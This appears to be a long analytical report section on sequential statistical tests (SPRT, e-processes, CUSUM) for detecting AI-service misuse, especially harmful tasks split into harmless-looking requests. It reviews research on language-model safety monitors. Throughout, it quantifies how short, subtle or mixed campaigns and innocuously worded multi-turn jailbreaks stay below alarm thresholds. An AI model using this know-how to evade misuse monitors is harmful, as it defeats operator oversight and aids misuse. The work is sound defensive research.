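The objection does hold for an attacker who makes exactly the same requests as a professional, in the same way, and never reveals the purpose. The likelihood ratio is then 1 for the whole history as well as for each request, so neither a longer record nor a better joint model will help. The service would need information from outside the requests, such as proof of the user's employment. Otherwise it could restrict the capability for all users, whatever their intent, which in this example would cut off 100 honest professionals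 to stop 100 campaigns.

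## Sequential hypothesis tests on a single stream of requests

A monitor that adds up evidence needs a rule for when to act on the total. The classical rule is the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), from Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The test works on a single stream of observations, such as all the requests from one account.

### Wald's test

The test compares the hypothesis that every request in the stream is ordinary use with the hypothesis that every request belongs to a campaign. The monitor starts a running sum at zero and adds the evidence from each request, measured in nats. If the sum reaches an upper threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and stops. If the sum falls to a lower threshold, the monitor clears the account and stops. Otherwise, the monitor waits for the next request.

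The thresholds depend only on the errors the service will tolerate. If α is the share of ordinary accounts it is willing to flag and β is the share of campaigns it is willing to miss, they are

upper threshold = ln((1 − β) / α), lower threshold = ln(β / (1 − α)).

Each history that ends in an alarm is at least B times as probable in a campaign as in ordinary use, where ln B is the upper threshold. Together, these histories have probability 1 − β in campaigns and α in ordinary use, so B cannot be larger than (1 − β) / α. Wald set B equal to this limit, which gives the upper formula, and the lower formula follows in the same way. Both are approximations because the sum usually jumps a little past a threshold instead of landing on it.

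Suppose the invented service accepts false alarms on 1 in 10,000 ordinary accounts and misses on 10% of campaigns. The alarm threshold is then about 9.1 nats, and the threshold for clearing an account is about −2.3. A flag adds 1.609 nats and an unflagged request subtracts 0.085, so an alarm takes at least six flags, while 28 unflagged requests in a row clear a new account.

Wald also found an approximation for the average number of requests, N, that the test needs to reach a decision on a campaign:

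E(N) ≈ ((1 − β) × upper threshold + β × lower threshold) / D,

where D is the average evidence per campaign request. The top line is the average sum when the test ends. Here 90% of campaigns end at 9.1 nats and 10% at −2.3, which averages 7.96. Dividing by 0.084 nats per request gives about 94 requests. The same reasoning gives about 45 requests for an ordinary account, whose sum falls by 0.051 nats per request on average.

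Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that among all tests with error rates at least as low, the SPRT needs the fewest observations on average under both hypotheses at once. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) call this "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect that a test could decide faster about campaigns by taking longer over ordinary accounts. The theorem assumes that observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which is one of two known in advance.

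According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the sequential test reduces the number of observations needed by 50% or more in many cases, compared with a fixed-length test. The reduction is slightly under 50% in the invented service, where a fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 175 requests from every account.

But 94 requests is far more than most known splits contain. The attacks that Glukhov and colleagues automated typically took six exchanges, and the tasks in the benchmark of Sun and colleagues have about four pieces each. A split of three steps yields 0.25 nats of evidence on average and one of thirteen steps yields 1.1, against a threshold of 9.1. A campaign of five steps or fewer can never trigger the alarm, even if the classifier flags every step. The chance of an alarm is one in a million with six steps and about one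 in 1,800 with thirteen. The test doesn't wrongly clear these campaigns either, because they end before there is enough evidence to decide.

To reach a decision in thirteen steps on average, the monitor would need 0.61 nats from each step, seven times what the classifier provides. For an average of three steps, it would need 2.65 nats from each, 31 times what the classifier provides.

### Catching port scans

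The SPRT has worked well in network security. Before attacking a network, an intruder often runs a port scan, trying many addresses to find machines that respond. In *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) treated each outside computer as a stream and recorded whether its first connection to each new address succeeded or failed. They called the method *threshold random walk* because the sum of evidence moves up and down until it reaches a threshold.

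They assumed that a benign computer's connections succeed 80% of the time and a scanner's 20% of the time. A failed connection is then four times as likely for a scanner as for a benign computer, so it adds 1.39 nats of evidence for scanning, and a successful one subtracts the same amount. A scanner's connection adds 0.83 nats on average, about ten times as much as a campaign step in the invented service.

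| | Port scans | Invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious event | Failed connection | Classifier flag |
| How often an attacker's step produces it | 80% | 10% |
| How often an ordinary step produces it | 20% | 2% |
| Average evidence per attacker's step | 0.83 nats | 0.084 nats |
| Tolerated false alarms | 1% of benign computers | 0.01% of ordinary accounts |
| Tolerated misses | 1% | 10% |
| Average steps to decide about an attacker | 5.4 | 94 |

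The stricter limit on false alarms explains only a small part of the difference, because the port-scan test would still need fewer than ten connections with the invented service's error rates.

Jung and colleagues ran the method on a day of traffic from each of two research laboratories. It caught all 129 scanners that the laboratories' existing system had found, after 4.0 connections on average at one site and 4.3 at the other. The existing system flagged a computer only after it had tried 20 addresses. At the larger site, the new method raised false alarms on 33 of 2,811 benign computers, or 1.2%, and 29 of those 33 were web crawlers and proxies. It raised no false alarms on the 96 benign computers at the smaller site.

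These error rates are less certain than they look because the laboratories had no reliable labels for most computers. Jung and colleagues counted an unlabelled computer as benign if fewer than 80% of the addresses it tried had failed to respond. Their method also uses failed connections to detect scanners, so they admit that their argument is "nearly circular". The result for the 129 known scanners doesn't have this problem, because the existing system had identified them by counting addresses.

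Scanners produce strong evidence because they don't know which addresses are in use, so many of their connections fail. An attacker who splits a task can instead choose requests that usually succeed. Even a scanner becomes much harder to detect when it guesses better. If 40% of its connections succeed instead of 20%, the average number of connections needed to detect it rises from 5.4 to 11.8.

Short streams limited this test too. It needs at least four connections to reach a decision, but at the larger site fewer than one in ten outside computers contacted that many addresses. Jung and colleagues left the rest out of their results.

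### Checking after every request

An ordinary statistical test controls the false alarm rate only at a single sample size chosen in advance. If a monitor repeats the test as requests arrive, each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) illustrates this with 10,000 simulated runs of up to 200 tosses of a fair coin. A test that should wrongly reject fairness in 5% of runs did so in 16.5% when applied at five points in each run. With unlimited checking, the rate typically rises to 100%, according to the textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024).

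Simple counting rules have a similar weakness. In the invented service, a rule that acts on accounts with three flags catches 0.7% of ordinary accounts after twenty requests, and 32% if the count continues to a hundred.

An *e-process* avoids the problem. It is a running score that is never negative and whose expected value under ordinary use is at most 1, no matter when the monitor stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the wealth of someone betting against a hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that an account is ordinary, and the bettor starts with one unit. If the account is ordinary, the bettor can't expect to profit, so large wealth is evidence that it isn't.

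*Ville's inequality* guarantees that the probability of an ordinary account's score ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the monitor stops as soon as the score reaches 1/α, and let q be the probability that this ever happens. The accounts that reach 1/α contribute at least q × 1/α to the expected score. That expectation is at most 1, so q is at most α.

The running likelihood ratio in Wald's test is an e-process, because its average for an ordinary request is exactly 1. To limit false alarms to 1 in 10,000 accounts, Ville's threshold is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, slightly higher than Wald's 9.1. With Ville's threshold, the service can drop the lower threshold and watch an account indefinitely. A campaign then takes an average of about 109 requests to reach the threshold.

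This lasting guarantee makes short campaigns hard to catch. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how far the real false-alarm rate falls below α. For a likelihood ratio, the gap after a given number of steps comes partly from sums that overshoot the threshold and partly from campaigns the test has not yet caught. So when a test has caught almost no campaigns, its false-alarm rate up to that point is a tiny fraction of α. In the invented service, the test with a 9.2-nat threshold catches about 0.03% of campaigns within thirteen requests and flags about three ordinary accounts in 100 million.

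If the service commits to judging only the first thirteen requests, it can use the rest of its allowance to raise recall. It can lower the threshold to about 5.6 nats, which an account reaches with four flags. This catches a hundred times as many thirteen-step campaigns, though still only 3.4% of them, and flags just under 1 in 10,000 ordinary accounts. Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem doesn't rule out this improvement, because it concerns the average length of a test that can run as long as it needs. The new rule's guarantee ends at the thirteenth request.

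### Applications to language models

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) used sequential testing to predict when an AI agent would fail at a task. A second model, the verifier, scored the work after each action. The two hypotheses were that the final answer would be right and that it would be wrong, so a false alarm meant stopping a run that would have succeeded.

E-valuator needs a set of past runs with known outcomes. It uses one part to train a simple classifier for each step, which converts the scores so far into an estimated likelihood ratio. Because the ratio is only an estimate, the guarantee behind Ville's threshold may not hold. E-valuator therefore uses the other part of the data to find the highest ratio each successful run reached, and sets a threshold that few such runs would exceed. This guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of past runs,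 the false-alarm rate stays within the limit.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics problems and other questions, and it stayed within the limit on all six. The following results are for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with a limit of 40% of successful runs.

| Method | Failing runs caught | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
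| Verifier's score, with the limit itself as the cutoff | 84% | 60% |
| Verifier's score, with a threshold set from past runs | 36% | 12% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, with a version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |

The last method exceeded the limit only slightly here, but it also did so on three other datasets. Sadhuka and colleagues think errors in the estimated ratios are the likely cause. E-valuator was also faster on a set of competition mathematics problems with a limit of 30%, taking 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

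A limit of 30% or 40% may be acceptable for saving computation, but a misuse monitor needs one thousands of times lower, which requires far more data. Under Sadhuka and colleagues' formula, with their usual settings, a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least about 128,000 successful runs. For a misuse monitor, these would have to be histories of accounts known to be ordinary. A random sample of that size from the invented service would contain about 13 campaigns. At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, so a single unnoticed campaign could raise it and cause the monitor to miss others like it. The service would also need enough known campaigns to estimate the likelihood ratios.

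In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (July 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with their own simpler monitor, which uses only the latest score and raises an alarm when it crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold from labelled past examples in two ways, one stricter than the other. All the monitors received the same scores.

On mathematics problems, the simple monitors caught about as many wrong answers as E-valuator and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. The speed comparison is a little unfair because it covers only the wrong answers that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. The version of E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit in two settings, again with estimated likelihood ratios.

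Schirmer and colleagues also used two collections of harmful exchanges. One, from Anthropic, contains multi-turn conversations in which people tried to get a model to misbehave. The E-valuator version that sets its threshold from data caught the most harmful conversations, but no monitor reached 80%. On FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, the simple monitors did best and caught nearly all the harmful ones. The FineHarm scores came from a classifier trained for that task, while the conversation scores came from a general-purpose one. Score quality also mattered a great deal in the mathematics test, where monitors with false alarms at about 30% caught over 90% of wrong answers using a dedicated verifier and about 50% using the model's own confidence.

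In the conversation test, the classifier read everything up to the current turn before giving its score, so the latest score could already reflect earlier evidence. If each request were scored separately, a fixed threshold would ignore earlier evidence, so this result does not show that accumulation is useless. The comparison suggests that when a good model reads the whole history, adding a complicated statistical test may help little. None of the data consisted of harmful tasks split into harmless-looking steps.

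### Where the assumptions fail

Wald's test requires an assumed rate at which the classifier flags a campaign's requests, and the invented service uses 10%. Suppose a subtler campaign draws flags on only 4% of its requests. That is twice the ordinary rate, but the sum falls by 0.017 nats per request on average, so the test is more likely to clear the campaign the longer it runs. The same happens with any campaign whose flag rate is below about 5%. A service could design the test for subtler campaigns, but catching them would take much longer.

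Ordinary users also vary. By Wald's approximations, an honest user whose requests draw flags 3% of the time instead of 2% has about a 0.35% chance of a false alarm, 35 times the intended rate. The test can't distinguish a security researcher with a flag rate of 10% from a campaign, and it will eventually flag 90% of such people. Ville's inequality doesn't protect these users, because it covers only those who fit the service's description of ordinary use. That description can also go out of date. Alsaleh and van Oorschot, in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, point out that machines and services on many networks come and go, which can make an honest user's connections fail. Xie notes that updates to a language model may change how it responds, and that its users adapt to its answers.

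The assumption of independence matters just as much. Ordinary people often ask several questions about one sensitive subject and then nothing similar for months. As an extreme case, suppose flags on ordinary requests always came in runs of eight, with the overall rate still at 2%. A single run would trigger an alarm on any account the test had not yet cleared. About 7% of ordinary accounts would have a run before being cleared, so the false alarm rate would be about 7% instead of the intended 0.01%. Dependence can also hide an attacker. Jung and colleagues note that a scanner alternating between active and inactive addresses would never reach either threshold, because each success cancels the failure before it.

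A service could correct for dependence between requests with a joint model of the whole history. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Wald's limits on the error rates would still hold, but his formula for the average number of observations would not. The figure of 94 requests therefore depends on the requests being independent, even if the service models the history perfectly.

The test also assumes that a stream is either entirely ordinary or entirely a campaign. An account that begins with ordinary use may be cleared before its campaign starts. Real accounts can also mix the two throughout, like the reseller's relay that Anthropic investigated. If half of an account's requests serve a campaign, its overall flag rate is 6%, and the sum rises by 0.017 nats per request instead of 0.084, so evidence accumulates about five times more slowly.

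Even an accurate probability from a classifier is not a likelihood ratio. A score is *calibrated* if, for example, 1% of the accounts that score 1% are running campaigns. In the invented service, where 0.01% of accounts run campaigns, a score of 1% multiplies the odds by about 100, which is 4.6 nats of evidence for a campaign. But if the developers calibrated the classifier on data in which half the accounts were running campaigns, the same score would be 4.6 nats of evidence against a campaign.

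Sadhuka and colleagues give an example of what happens when a monitor ignores this. Their hypothetical verifier accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. A monitor that stops every run with a chance below 1% would stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, because the many unpromising runs produce about as many successes as the few promising ones. Its false-alarm rate is therefore about 50%, although the threshold might seem to limit it to 1%.

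Finally, a guarantee about scores doesn't extend to what the scores are meant to measure. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) acknowledges this about its own method, which uses an e-process to decide when a model can stop reasoning. Ville's inequality limits how often the score crosses the threshold by chance, but it doesn't limit how often stopping early gives a wrong answer. In a misuse monitor, the inequality likewise applies to the pattern of flags, not to the user's intent.

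## Detecting the moment an account turns to misuse

Wald's test assumes that an account is either ordinary throughout or running a campaign from its first request, but real accounts can change. For example, the activist who hacked political organisations with stolen API keys used accounts that honest customers had already been using. *Change-point detection*, the branch of statistics that deals with such cases, assumes that behaviour is ordinary up to some unknown moment and different afterwards. It aims to raise an alarm soon after that moment.

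A plain running sum is slow to detect misuse that starts after a long history of ordinary requests, for example when someone takes over an account. In the invented service, an ordinary request lowers the sum by 0.051 nats on average, so after 200 of them the sum is about −10. If a campaign then begins, each of its requests adds 0.084 nats on average, so it takes about 120 of them just to bring the sum back to zero.

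### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, which removes this deficit by never letting the sum fall below zero. If W is the current sum and ℓ is the evidence from the next request in nats, then

new W = max(0, W + ℓ), starting from W = 0.

The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. The following table compares the two sums for an account that has made 200 ordinary requests, assuming its CUSUM is then zero.

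| Next requests | Plain sum | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | −10.25 | 0 |
| One flagged | −8.64 | 1.61 |
| Three unflagged | −8.90 | 1.35 |
| One flagged | −7.29 | 2.96 |
| 35 unflagged | −10.27 | 0 |

After the 35 unflagged requests, the CUSUM is back at zero, so neither the two flags nor the honest history affects how it scores a campaign that starts now. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that the CUSUM is equivalent to trying every possible starting point for the change and keeping the one that makes the evidence strongest.

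The last time the sum was zero therefore estimates when the change happened, so an investigator can start reading there. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses this to estimate where an attack string begins inside a longer prompt.

An older method, the Shewhart chart from industrial quality control, tests each measurement alone, as a stateless monitor does. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), it is the method most likely to raise an alarm at the moment of the change, for a given rate of false alarms. CUSUM does better when a later alarm is still useful, especially if the change is small.

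### False alarms and delay

The *average run length to false alarm* is the average number of ordinary requests that a monitor processes before it raises an alarm by mistake. *Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of a campaign and the alarm. A higher threshold increases both.

The delay also depends on when the change happens and what came before it. In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a detector by its worst case, meaning the moment of change and the earlier history that together make its average delay longest. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first minimax theory of change detection. Lorden showed that if the average run length must be at least γ, the shortest possible worst-case delay is approximately

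ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence per campaign request. Roughly speaking, a detector needs ln γ nats to be wrong so rarely, and each request supplies D of them. The approximation becomes exact, in proportion, as γ grows, and CUSUM achieves it.

George Moustakides strengthened the result in 1986 by proving that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion, meaning that no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. The theorem assumes independent observations with known distributions before and after the change.

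In the invented service, a threshold of 13.8 nats guarantees an average of at least a million ordinary requests between false alarms, because e to the power 13.8 is about a million. The detection delay is 13.8 / 0.084, or roughly 164 campaign requests. If each of the 1,000,000 accounts sends 20 requests a day, the service handles 20 million requests and raises at most about 20 false alarms daily. Each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 27 requests to the delay.

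This guarantee understates the average run length. A closer calculation for these flag rates gives about 35 million requests, or roughly one false alarm every two days. The service could therefore lower the threshold to about 10.3 nats, which would bring the average run length back to about a million requests and cut the delay to roughly 120 requests.

Unlike Ville's inequality, a run length doesn't limit the chance that an ordinary account ever triggers an alarm. CUSUM will eventually flag every ordinary account that stays active long enough.

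Even a delay of 120 requests is far too long to catch the short campaigns in most experiments. At the lower threshold, an alarm takes at least seven flags. If the sum starts at zero, a thirteen-step campaign has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of drawing enough flags, and a six-step campaign can't trigger an alarm.

Lorden's criterion may also be the wrong one for such campaigns. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that minimising average delay may not be appropriate when a change is brief and a late alarm is nearly worthless. A detector should then maximise the chance of an alarm before the change ends. For six-step campaigns, the service could count flags among each account's last six requests and raise an alarm at four. This would catch about 0.13% of the campaigns and raise about 30 false alarms a day. The flags are too weak for campaigns this short, as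 they were for Wald's test.

Longer streams can also be uninformative. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) ran CUSUM and four other detectors, calibrated to limit false alarms, on measures of answer quality in 100-turn dialogues. A single dialogue contained only enough evidence to detect very large drops in quality.

### When other detectors fit better

CUSUM needs no estimate of how often accounts turn to misuse. If a service has one, it can use the Bayesian method that Albert Shiryaev developed in the 1960s, which tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. Let ρ be the chance that an ordinary account turns to misuse at its next request, and let L be the likelihood ratio of what the monitor then observes. The update has two steps:

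q = p + (1 − p)ρ, then new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

Suppose the probability p that an account has already turned to misuse is 1%, and the chance ρ that it turns at any given request is tiny. A flag then raises p to 4.8%, and an unflagged request lowers it to 0.92%. A service that acts when p reaches 90% can expect at most 10% of its alarms to be false, which is more directly useful to know than a run length. Shiryaev's method also has the shortest average delay for a given probability of false alarm. But the 10% limit holds only if ρ and the flag rates are right, and a service that knows only about the campaigns it caught will tend to underestimate ρ.

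The related Shiryaev-Roberts procedure does not use ρ. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that it is the best choice when the change comes long after monitoring began, so it suits accounts with a long history.

A moving average is simpler. The *exponentially weighted moving average* is

new Z = λX + (1 − λ)Z,

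where X is the latest score and λ sets how quickly old scores fade. It requires no model of either ordinary use or misuse, so it suits a service that cannot estimate likelihood ratios but expects a large change. In the invented service, let X be 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 0.1. A request then loses half its weight after about seven more. On ordinary accounts Z averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.03, while a campaign raises the average only to 0.10. A threshold high enough to keep false alarms rare would lie well above 0.10, so the monitor would miss most campaigns. A smaller λ would reduce the noise, but Z would then respond more slowly.

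Some detectors allow for misuse of unknown strength. A *generalised likelihood ratio* detector uses whichever flag rate in a range of possible rates best fits the data, while a mixture detector averages over the range. Xie and colleagues note that such detectors usually cannot work from a single running number, so they need more computation or a limited window of past data. They would help with a subtle campaign that draws flags on 4% of its requests, where a CUSUM designed for 10% drifts downwards. But even a detector designed for exactly 4% would have a delay of about 1,700 requests at the same false-alarm limit, according to Lorden's formula.

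A service may not know what form misuse will take. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that generates a new hypothesis about what has changed as each observation arrives, bets on that hypothesis, and compares the next observation with a sample of earlier data. In their experiments, a sample of 30 was enough to control the average run length. They describe a trade-off in using any fixed measure of change. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was built for but may miss others, while a broad one responds to more kinds of change but less strongly. Their method avoids fixing the measure in advance, but it tests for any change, harmful or not.

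### CUSUM on whole conversations

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually talks a model into giving a harmful answer. At each turn, the system computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from the internal activity of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, that has processed the conversation so far. It converts the score to log-odds, subtracts a baseline (the average log-odds in benign conversations), and adds the result to a CUSUM.

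SafeDream raises an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold. If the sum is somewhat below the threshold, a small second model predicts eight continuations of three turns each with messages drawn from attacks, and eight more with messages drawn from benign conversations. If the attack messages would push the sum much higher than the benign ones, SafeDream raises the alarm early.

Yan and colleagues tested it on three collections of attacks. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a benign conversation on the same topic and of similar length, so that the topic alone would not reveal which conversations were attacks.

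| Collection | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged | Average lead before the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| SafeDialBench | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.20 turns |
| SafeMTData | 89.7% | 8.0% | 1.06 turns |

On average, the five stateless classifiers in the comparison raised their alarms after the harmful answer. The lead is an improvement because it gives a service time to stop the answer.

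CUSUM's contribution to this result is less clear. Without it, the system caught 93.8% of the XGuard-Train attacks, with a longer lead of 1.49 turns, but flagged 13.8% of benign conversations. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But raising the threshold of the version without CUSUM would also have reduced its false alarms, and they do not compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate.

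The false-alarm rates are high for a large service. XGuard-Train conversations average about five turns, so a rate of 7.9% per conversation means roughly one false alarm every 60 turns. If the invented service's 20 million daily requests came in five-turn conversations, SafeDream would flag about 316,000 benign conversations a day.

### Combining the peak with persistence

Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, proposes a much cheaper formula for software that sits between an application and a model and has to decide within microseconds. It searches each message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims of special authority, and gives each category a weight. The score for a conversation is

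highest turn score + 0.45 × share of turns with a match + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1),

plus bonuses for steadily rising scores and for near-identical repeated messages. The software blocks a conversation at 0.7. Four turns that each score 0.5 in one category give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, so the software blocks them. A single match of 0.3 in four turns gives 0.41 and passes.

Corll designed the formula to replace a weighted average, which can never exceed the highest single score. If every turn scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs, below the 0.7 threshold. The threshold is part of the problem, because a 20-turn conversation with only one such turn averages at most 0.03, so a lower threshold could still have separated the two conversations.

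Despite its name, the formula does not accumulate evidence as CUSUM does. Its second term is the share of turns that match, so 20 matching turns out of 20 score no higher than four out of four. The formula would also work poorly on a long account history. Four consecutive matches after 200 clean messages would score only 0.51, whereas four consecutive flags would raise a CUSUM in the invented service to 6.4 nats, nearly half of the 13.8-nat threshold.

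The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT conversations. But Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from known attack sentences in the same categories that the formula detects. On SafeMTData, where attackers use innocuous language, it caught none of the attacks.

The weights also don't measure the strength of evidence. When Corll raised the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%, because every fully persistent attack in the categories weighted 0.3 reached the threshold at once. A likelihood ratio would compare how often each phrase occurs in attacks with how often it occurs in ordinary use.

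### Whether the optimality theorem applies to learned scores

Yan and colleagues cite Moustakides's theorem as a reason to use CUSUM, but the theorem covers sums of log-likelihood ratios. SafeDream instead adds up risk scores that each reflect the whole conversation so far. One suspicious message can therefore raise the score at every later turn, and the sum will count it repeatedly.

A log-likelihood ratio is negative on average in ordinary use, which is why false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises. SafeDream loses this property because it subtracts the benign average, so its scores average about zero in benign conversations and their sum does not tend to fall. Centring the scores this way in the invented service would cut the average run length at a threshold of 13.8 nats from more than a million requests to roughly 3,500. The effect is small over five turns but would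 be serious over the life of an account. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the baseline halfway between the average scores before and after the change.

Itkin also worked out how much information a learned score can lose. The task was to notice when a language model starts to make things up partway through an answer, soon after the first false token (a word or part of a word). Itkin proved that a CUSUM on a learned score achieves Lorden's limit only if the score is a log-likelihood ratio, apart from a change of scale or a constant. The monitor's measurements carried an estimated 3.5 nats of information per token, but the trained score used only 0.78 nats, and rescaling it could not recover the rest.

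With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the trained CUSUM caught 24% of the errors. It took an average of 11.5 tokens to catch these, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3. Most of its advantage over a simple linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. A more flexible classifier without accumulation reduced the average delay from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM cut it to 13.4.

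A score can also separate attacks from harmless records so poorly that accumulating it is useless. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a CUSUM monitor on attacks that express harmful intent in unfamiliar wording. The monitor flagged 12.1% of the attacks and 15.1% of the harmless records. The scores did not tend to rise during an attack, so the paper calls the optimality guarantee "inapplicable rather than violated".

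### Escalation is not task splitting

The SafeDream results concern gradual escalation rather than task splitting. Yan and colleagues count an attack as successful at the first answer that at least two of three safety classifiers, which see only that answer, judge harmful. Every successful attack therefore contains a reply that is harmful by itself, whereas a well-split task may contain none. The same classifiers supplied the labels for training the risk score, so the system learned to anticipate harmful replies but had no training on sequences of harmless replies that add up to something harmful. Corll's attacks do not test task splitting either, because they contain openly suspicious phrases.

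A fair test would need split tasks with the start of misuse marked, along with matched benign conversations. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* comes closer. It marks a "harm window" in its transcripts, from an agent's first harmful commitment to when it completes the goal, and checks whether a monitor's first alarm falls inside that window. Running CUSUM on the benchmark's split tasks would show whether accumulating evidence can raise an alarm in time.

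CUSUM may work poorly here because it compresses an account's history into one number. *Magnet* (2026), which studies tasks split across sessions, found that compressing a history along a single dimension was a poor fit because irrelevant content could hide the signal. CUSUM's score for each request could take earlier requests into account, but the monitor would then need a separate record of those requests.

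### New accounts and new jobs

CUSUM can also detect an account created for misuse, which never changes because its first request already belongs to the campaign. Veeravalli and Banerjee prove that CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change comes at the first observation, because the sum then starts from zero, its lowest possible value. The figure of 164 requests already applies to this case.

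Resetting the sum doesn't help with a new account, however, because there is no deficit to remove. The plain sum takes about 109 requests to reach Ville's threshold of 9.2 nats, which limits each ordinary account's lifetime chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000. CUSUM is therefore most useful for stolen accounts and users whose intentions change. If most attackers open new accounts, it adds little to the sequential test.

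A detector that learns what is normal from each account's own history would miss a campaign run from a new account, because it would treat the campaign as normal. The baseline has to come from other users. A service could also treat newness as a warning sign, but Sun and colleagues point out that this works only if ordinary requests do not also come from equally new accounts.

The detector can also correctly find a change that is harmless. Suppose an accountant takes a job in security testing, and the share of their requests that are flagged rises from 2% to 10%. The CUSUM can't distinguish this from the start of a campaign, and at 20 requests a day it will raise an alarm after about eight days.

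Raising the threshold lowers precision, because the detector misses campaigns before it stops flagging honest users. The accountant may keep the job for years and will eventually cross any threshold, while a campaign stops when the attacker has what they need.

Xie and colleagues call a change that should not trigger an alarm a *nuisance change*. To ignore it, a detector must compare the campaign with the new job instead of with the user's old behaviour. If security testers drew flags on 6% of their requests and campaigns on 10%, each campaign request would add only 0.012 nats of evidence on average, and reaching the 13.8-nat threshold would take about 1,160 requests. If both drew flags on 10%, the flags could not distinguish them.

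Some harmless changes, such as the model updates that Xie mentions, are easier to recognise because they affect everyone. An update that raised the ordinary flag rate from 2% to 6% would make the CUSUM rise on nearly every account, and the service could then estimate a new baseline for all of them.

One person's new job gives no such clue. If a reviewer cleared the accountant's account, the same evidence would build up again and trigger another alarm about eight days later. The service could prevent this by raising that account's baseline to 10%, but the monitor would then not detect a campaign by the accountant, or by someone who stole the account, that drew flags at the same rate.

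## Language models that read the accumulated history, and how early they raise the alarm

A CUSUM reduces an account's history to a running total, but a language model can read the requests themselves. After each step, the service shows the model the history so far and asks what the requests could achieve together. If the combined purpose looks suspicious enough, the monitor raises an alarm.

### A judgement in place of a sum

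A typical design appears in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, a collection of about 6,200 transcripts that University of Oxford researchers built in 2026. After every message, a language model reads the whole conversation so far, writes two or three sentences of reasoning and rates the overall intention of the tasks from 1 (harmless) to 10 (clearly malicious). The monitor averages five such ratings and raises an alarm when the average reaches a threshold.

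The rating is an informal estimate of the joint evidence. A language model may identify the purpose of a set of requests without being given a list of harmful combinations, and it may treat ten phrasings of one question as a single question.

However, the rating has no built-in limit on false alarms because it is not a likelihood ratio. Ville's inequality works because a likelihood ratio averages 1 in ordinary use, and a model's ratings need not have any comparable property. The service has to choose the threshold by running the monitor on ordinary traffic, and it has to test whole conversations, since a monitor that gives a new rating after every message has many chances to raise a false alarm.

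In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained a small text classifier that wrongly flagged 10.7% of harmless prompts when given each prompt in full. When the same material arrived over several turns and the classifier ran after each one, it flagged every harmless conversation. Qiu and Li had chosen the threshold using complete prompts, and the classifier probably scored unfinished text differently.

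Ratings can also be too coarse to meet a strict limit on false alarms. In the Oxford researchers' main tests with the model Gemma 4, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type had no usable threshold when false alarms were limited to 2% of harmless conversations.

Rereading the whole history after each new message takes a lot of compute. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, the monitor reads the equivalent of 465 messages instead of 30. But the monitor can be a small model. A version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters had an AUC of 0.94 on split tasks, compared with 0.96 for one with 27 billion. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. With another model, Qwen3.6, it made the monitor write 38 to 113 times as much text and slightly lowered the AUC.

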